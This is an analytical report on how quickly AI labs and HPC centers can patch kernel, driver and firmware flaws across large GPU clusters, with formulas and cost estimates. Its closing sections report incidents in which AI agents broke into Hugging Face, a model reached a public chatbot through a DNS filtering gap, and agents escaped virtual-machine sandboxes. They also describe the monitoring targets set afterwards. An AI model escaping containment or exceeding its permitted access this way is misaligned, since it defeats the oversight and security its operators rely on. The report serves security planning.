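| MetaCentrum | Copy Fail and Dirty Frag | All managed machines | Update and reboot | Not given | At most 12 days from Copy Fail's publication |
| OSC | CVE-2026-23111 | 3 clusters | Rolling reboot | Continued | 11 days |
| LUMI | Not named, July | 1 supercomputer | Close logins, then reboot gradually | Most continued, some ended | 65 hours to reopen; reboots took longer |
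| TUHH | Not named | All AlmaLinux 9 machines | Shut down until patched | Not given | At least 12 days |

With Copy Fail, the centers that stopped everything could easily meet a three-day deadline. Those that blocked the attack first were protected just as soon and kept jobs running, but they still had to reboot later. Among the slower centers, OSC was waiting for its users' jobs to finish, while LUMI and TUHH were waiting for software, which would not have arrived sooner if they had stopped jobs earlier.

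These records probably make patching look somewhat easier than it is, because a center that has finished is more likely to publish an end time than one still patching its last few nodes.

### How does a frontier lab differ from these centers?

A shared university cluster runs many small jobs for different people, and some of those jobs don't save checkpoints, so stopping everything can destroy days of work. A lab with one large job can save a checkpoint first, so stopping everything suits the lab better.

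The centers also have many users they can't vouch for. Love notes that jobs on Manchester's grid run under a shared account for each experiment, so the team can't directly trace a job to a particular person. Having such users gave the centers a strong reason to close within hours and to spend time looking for intruders. A lab that runs only reviewed code has less reason to hurry.

Large AI companies such as Meta generally have more automation than a university. If Georgia Tech's staff could bring nearly 2,000 nodes back in under a day with little time to prepare, a well-prepared lab should be able to update the kernels on as many nodes at least as fast.

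That comparison covers only the kernel, which nearly all these emergencies involved. Drivers and firmware were updated more slowly. Groningen updated its GPU drivers on 26 May to fix issues that NVIDIA had described, almost four weeks after it had dealt with Copy Fail. Its older V100 GPUs needed a different version because the newest drivers no longer support them. Its changelog lists a BIOS update in August 2025 and firmware updates to all nodes in August 2026, both during planned maintenance. An urgent firmware flaw would have been much harder to patch quickly than Copy Fail.

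Centers can also reopen before every node is ready. After another kernel flaw in July, the University of Tartu restarted its cluster while a few older GPU nodes still needed upgrades, according to UTHPC's *Newly Disclosed Linux kernel Security Incident*. A large training job needs its full set of nodes, and none of these centers reported restarting a job across thousands of newly patched nodes.

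## How fast could a lab patch thousands of GPU nodes?

A lab training on 2,048 nodes could install a tested fix on all of them in a little over two hours if it stopped the job, or in about 36 hours if the job kept running. Testing the fix beforehand could add between a few hours and four days. Both installation times assume that a node takes two hours to update and check and that nearly every node returns to service afterwards, but there is little published evidence on either point.

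### The formulas

The estimate uses five quantities:

- N is the number of nodes in the training job.
- S is the number of spare nodes outside it.
- u is the time needed to update one node and check it.
- r is how long the job pauses for each swap.
- T is the time spent testing the fix before the rollout.

A rolling update that starts with the spares takes k = ⌈N/S⌉ swaps, where the brackets mean rounding up. There is one round of updates before the first swap and one after each swap, so:

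- Time until every node has the fix ≈ T + (k + 1)u
- Total pause in training ≈ kr

In a stop-everything update, all the nodes update in parallel:

- Time until every node has the fix ≈ T + u + repairs
- Total pause in training ≈ u + r + repairs

Repairs delay the restart only if more nodes fail to come back than the spares can replace.

### A job on 16,384 GPUs

Suppose the job runs on 2,048 nodes with eight GPUs each, and the lab has 123 spare nodes, or 6% of the job's size, similar to the share Alibaba keeps. We also assume that each node takes two hours to update and check, and we leave out testing for now.

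Dividing 2,048 by 123 gives 16.65, so the rolling update needs 17 swaps and 18 rounds of updates, which take 36 hours. If each swap requires an ordinary 6.5-minute restart, the job pauses for about 1.8 hours in total and loses 30,000 GPU-hours. With 20-second live swaps, it pauses for about six minutes in total and loses 1,500 GPU-hours. If the lab stops everything instead, the job pauses for two hours plus one restart and loses about 35,000 GPU-hours.

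At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, those losses come to about $83,000, $4,200 and $95,000. None is large for a job of this size. Lao and colleagues estimate that a 16,000-GPU job already loses more than an hour a day to ordinary interruptions.

With ordinary restarts, then, a rolling update saves very little training time. If the operator also spends a minute saving a checkpoint before each stop, it saves none. In general, a rolling update loses less training than stopping everything only if kr is less than u + r, which means that

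r < u/(k − 1)

With 17 swaps and a two-hour update, swapping loses less training time than stopping everything only if each restart takes under 7.5 minutes. If restarts take 6.5 minutes, stopping everything loses less time whenever a node takes less than 104 minutes to update. A kernel fix could easily be that quick if the operator installs the new kernel in advance and only has to reboot and check the nodes.

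The rolling figures also leave out the work that the spare nodes could otherwise do. Updating 2,171 nodes for two hours each uses about 35,000 GPU-hours with either method, but a rolling update takes that time from the spare pool. A lab that normally runs small experiments on its spares would have to stop those experiments for a day and a half.

### What changes at 100,000 GPUs?

A job on 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 nodes, so a 6% spare pool is 750 nodes. The lab again needs 17 swaps and 36 hours, because the number of swaps depends on the ratio of nodes to spares. The table uses Meta's upper figure of ten minutes for a restart at this size.

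| Method | Time to update every node | Training paused, 16,384 GPUs | GPU-hours lost, 16,384 GPUs | Training paused, 100,000 GPUs | GPU-hours lost, 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, ordinary restarts | 36 hours | 1.8 hours | 30,000 | 2.8 hours | 283,000 |
| Rolling, 20-second swaps | 36 hours | 6 minutes | 1,500 | 6 minutes | 9,400 |
| Stop everything | 2 hours | 2.1 hours | 35,000 | 2.2 hours | 217,000 |

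Ten minutes is above the 7.5-minute limit, so at this size a rolling update with ordinary restarts loses more training than stopping everything and takes 34 hours longer. Live swaps would change that, but nobody has published a test of 20-second swaps on more than 1,024 GPUs.

The result also depends on the spare pool growing with the job. With only 123 spares for 12,500 nodes, the rollout would need 102 swaps and take 8.6 days.

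The formula also works for NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks if N and S are numbers of racks. A 16,384-GPU job uses 228 racks, and with 14 spare racks the lab again needs 17 swaps.

### Which input matters most?

The next table returns to the 2,048-node job and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Rolling update | Stop everything |
|---|---|---|
| None: 123 spares, 2-hour updates, no testing | 36 hours | 2 hours |
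| 8 spares | 21 days | 2 hours |
| 41 spares | 4.3 days | 2 hours |
| 205 spares | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 512 spares | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 30-minute updates | 9 hours | 30 minutes |
| 4-hour updates | 3 days | 4 hours |
| 8-hour updates | 6 days | 8 hours |
| 1 day of testing | 2.5 days | 26 hours |
| 4 days of testing | 5.5 days | 4.1 days |

The length of the pause, r, doesn't appear in the table because it has almost no effect on when the last node gets the fix. Replacing 6.5-minute restarts with 20-second swaps saves nearly 29,000 GPU-hours, but the nodes are still vulnerable for 36 hours. Once swaps are quick, patching speed depends on testing, update time and spare capacity.

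A lab with few spare nodes can't use a rolling update for urgent fixes. If a lab kept spares in the same proportion as ByteDance keeps for failures, a 2,048-node cluster would have eight, and the rollout would miss a two-week deadline by a week.

A lab can also use the formula to work out how many spares a deadline requires. If every node must have the fix within D hours, then

S ≥ N / ((D − T)/u − 1)

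To meet a three-day deadline with one day of testing and two-hour updates, the lab needs 90 spare nodes. If the deadline is two weeks and testing takes four days, 18 are enough.

The lab also needs some spares for ordinary failures. At the rate in Meta's 2026 job, it would have about seven failures in 36 hours. Holding back eight spares leaves 115 for the update, which then takes only two hours longer.

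### How long does one node take?

Two hours is slightly optimistic for a complete firmware update. On an H100 server, installation alone takes about 110 minutes if the motherboard components update in parallel, which leaves ten minutes for the power cycle, restart and checks. If the components update one after another, the motherboard takes 85 minutes instead of 69, according to NVIDIA, and installation alone exceeds two hours. Three hours would be a safer assumption. It would lengthen the rolling update to 54 hours and increase the GPU-hours lost by stopping everything to about 51,000.

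Installation times also vary between releases. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* gives 34 minutes for updating the motherboard components in parallel, half the 2026 figure, but 92 minutes for updating them one after another. So a lab should remeasure u for each release, particularly if it has a three-day deadline.

Patching a single component can be much faster. NVIDIA's user manual for the switch trays in GB200 racks gives estimated update times of 12 minutes for the management controller, four for the BIOS and two for a programmable logic chip. Restarting and checking the rack may take longer than installing the update.

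For kernel updates, the best evidence on individual nodes comes from Georgia Tech's incident log. Within 1 hour 42 minutes of the shutdown, staff had protected and reopened the small group of nodes that transfer data, which fits the two-hour assumption. But the first cluster of compute nodes took nearly 19 hours to reopen.

The reason the compute nodes took so much longer isn't in the log. The staff were rebuilding nodes instead of just rebooting them, and they may have paused overnight or spent hours on checks. They may also have had to update the nodes in batches, because the servers that supply a new system image can become a bottleneck when thousands of nodes download it together.

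The stop-everything formula assumes that a lab can update all its nodes at once. If the lab could update only 200 at a time, its 2,171 nodes would need 11 batches and 22 hours, close to Georgia Tech's time, and the lost training would be worth about $1 million. The rolling update would still take 36 hours, because it never updates more than 123 nodes together, and it would cost less than a tenth as much.

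A lab should find out how many nodes it can update in parallel before it relies on stopping the whole cluster to patch it. If it can update every node at once, the stop is short and wastes fairly little GPU time. Otherwise, a rolling update is better for any fix that can wait a day and a half.

### What if some nodes don't come back?

Operators don't seem to publish the share of nodes that fail after a reboot or a firmware update. Vashishtha doesn't give the safety threshold that froze the firmware rollout or the share of machines that failed.

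The effect on the estimate is easier to work out. Let p be the share of nodes that fail after the update, and suppose that nobody repairs them during the rollout. The first round yields S(1 − p) usable nodes, the second S(1 − p)², and so on, so each swap moves fewer nodes than the last. However long the rollout continues, the swaps can never replace more than

S(1 − p)/p

nodes in total. The rollout can finish only if that is at least N, which means that p can't exceed S/(N + S). With 123 spares, the limit is 5.7%.

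| Nodes that fail after the update | Failed nodes in total | Swaps needed | Rolling update | Spares left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17 | 36 hours | 123 |
| 1% | 22 | 19 | 40 hours | 101 |
| 2% | 43 | 21 | 44 hours | 80 |
| 5% | 109 | 41 | 84 hours | 14 |

A failure rate of 1% or 2% barely slows the rollout, but a rate of 5% more than doubles the time it takes. Close to the limit, the lab would be patching only a handful of nodes at a time, with almost no spare nodes left to cover ordinary hardware failures.

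The same 5.7% limit on failed nodes applies if the lab stops everything. The job can restart after two hours on the nodes that came back, unless more than 5.7% failed. In that case, it has to wait for repairs or restart on fewer GPUs. If 8% failed, for example, the lab would be 51 nodes short, and every hour of waiting would cost about $45,000.

The lab still needs spares here, even though it isn't swapping anything. If each node has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to come back, the chance that all 2,048 return is 0.999^2048, or 13%. Without spares, the job would probably have to wait for someone to fix a node.

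These calculations treat failures as independent, but a fault in the update procedure can affect every node. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes an example on servers with NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 board. When the server is off, its remote-management controller doesn't list the GPU board, so the firmware update fails an inventory check. If a lab powered off its whole cluster before starting the update, the update could fail on every server. The servers might then restart normally with the old firmware, so the operator has to check the installed version as well as whether each node works.

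A lab can catch many such mistakes by testing the update on the spares before it stops the job. If an update breaks 5% of nodes, about six of the 123 spares should fail. The lab updates the spares in two hours, runs a training benchmark on their 984 GPUs for four hours, then stops the job and updates the rest in another two. Every node has the fix after about eight hours, and the lab loses the same 35,000 GPU-hours of training. Testing for only four hours is probably a reasonable risk when attackers are already exploiting a kernel flaw.

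### Ranges for each kind of fix

The time needed to patch the cluster varies widely between fixes, so the table gives ranges for the 2,048-node job with 123 spares. The testing and update times are assumptions based on the evidence above, except in the first row, where the range comes from observed cases.

| Fix | Testing | Update time per node | Stop everything | Rolling update | Observed cases |
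|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Included in the total | No drain needed | Not needed | About 2 to 26 hours, with the job running | Manchester, 2 hours; Cloudflare, a little over a day |
| Kernel or driver | 4 to 24 hours | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 4.5 to 26 hours | 13 to 60 hours | 8 to 21 hours for centers that stopped everything; 11 days for Ohio's rolling update |
| Firmware | 1 to 4 days | 2 to 4 hours | 1.1 to 4.2 days | 2.5 to 7 days | About 18 days for Vashishtha's releases, including testing |

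For kernel fixes, the observed stop-everything times fall within the estimated range, but they are only a rough check on it because the centers had less time for testing and some may have installed only mitigations at first. Ohio took much longer than the rolling estimate because it waited for jobs to end. A lab that can move its job onto updated spare nodes doesn't have to wait.

The gap is wider for firmware, mainly because Vashishtha's schedule covers routine releases across many regions. There is no well-documented case of a large cluster installing an urgent firmware fix in a few days, so the firmware row has the weakest support.

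The table leaves out fixes to an H100 server's motherboard logic, which could mean unplugging 12,288 power supplies by hand.

A lab could meet a three-day deadline for most kernel fixes by either method. To meet it for firmware, the lab would have to shorten its testing or stop the job. Two weeks is enough for everything in the table. But these estimates start when a fix exists, while a deadline usually starts when the flaw or the attacks on it become public. Some centers waited days for a fix in July 2026.

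### Would a lab choose to stop?

OpenAI has stopped some of its most important training for security reasons, and for much longer than a patch would need. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company intended to release, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

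An OpenAI model that should have seen only a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses. OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later decision to extend the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing.

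These pauses were for containment (keeping the models inside their intended environment), so they aren't direct evidence about patching. But the September pause lasted about 11 days, and leaving 16,384 H100s idle for that long would cost about $12 million, roughly 125 times as much as the two-hour stop in the estimate. The real cost would be lower if OpenAI used some of the hardware for other work. Even so, a company willing to pause for that long could easily accept a few hours of downtime for a kernel fix.

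OpenAI's monitoring also suggests that it is willing to use extra computing for security. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity being watched. Stopping everything for two hours once every two weeks would take 0.6% of training time. Even if a new kernel flaw appeared every week, as happened for a while after Copy Fail, the loss would be only 1.3%.

However, OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, whereas a patch deals with an attack that may never come, so managers may find it harder to justify idle GPUs. Competition adds to this difficulty. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not think a pause on its most capable models was necessary if its safeguards were followed, and that the two companies' release schedules might diverge as both prepared to go public. The title of Axios' *AI labs face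 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the wider problem that a lab may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone.

OpenAI says that its pause hurt it competitively and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by the company's leaders. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it was proposing rules that would also bind its rivals.

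A rival gains little from a two-hour stop, or even a full day, so competition is a much better reason to avoid an open-ended pause than to avoid a patch. The greater risk for the lab is that the update goes wrong and a short stop becomes a long one, which is a reason to test on the spares first. Lao and colleagues assume that operators will patch during a run, because training lasts for weeks or months and they write that security upgrades can't be deferred that long.

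On clusters that run AI agents, patching and containment also overlap. OpenAI paused in September because its safety case, the argument that training was safe enough to continue, assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet. A publicly known kernel flaw that lets an agent escape its sandbox would undermine the same kind of assumption. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's later tests, agents combined software flaws to break out of lightweight virtual machines and run code on the servers underneath. The agents had instructions to look for weaknesses, and some had source code to help them.

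A lab could also stop only the work that depends on the vulnerable software, such as its agents' jobs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quickly restored a more limited way for its models to run code, then decided separately when each type of work could resume. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new environments.

### Have labs promised to patch within a set time?

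No frontier lab appears to have published a deadline for patching its training clusters. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was accepting strict limits on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity while the vulnerabilities are patched", but it gave no date for finishing the patches.

The closest thing to a published commitment covers suspicious behavior by models. In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting such behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

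The September incident shows how far practice can differ from such a target. According to DIGIT, monitoring detected the model's activity within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the first unauthorized connection. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, the run should have been stopped within about 75 minutes under the August rules.

Finding every affected system can take longer still. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, staff had reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible. Six days later, the company found another little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. A lab could similarly report meeting a patching deadline while nodes missing from its inventory remained unpatched.
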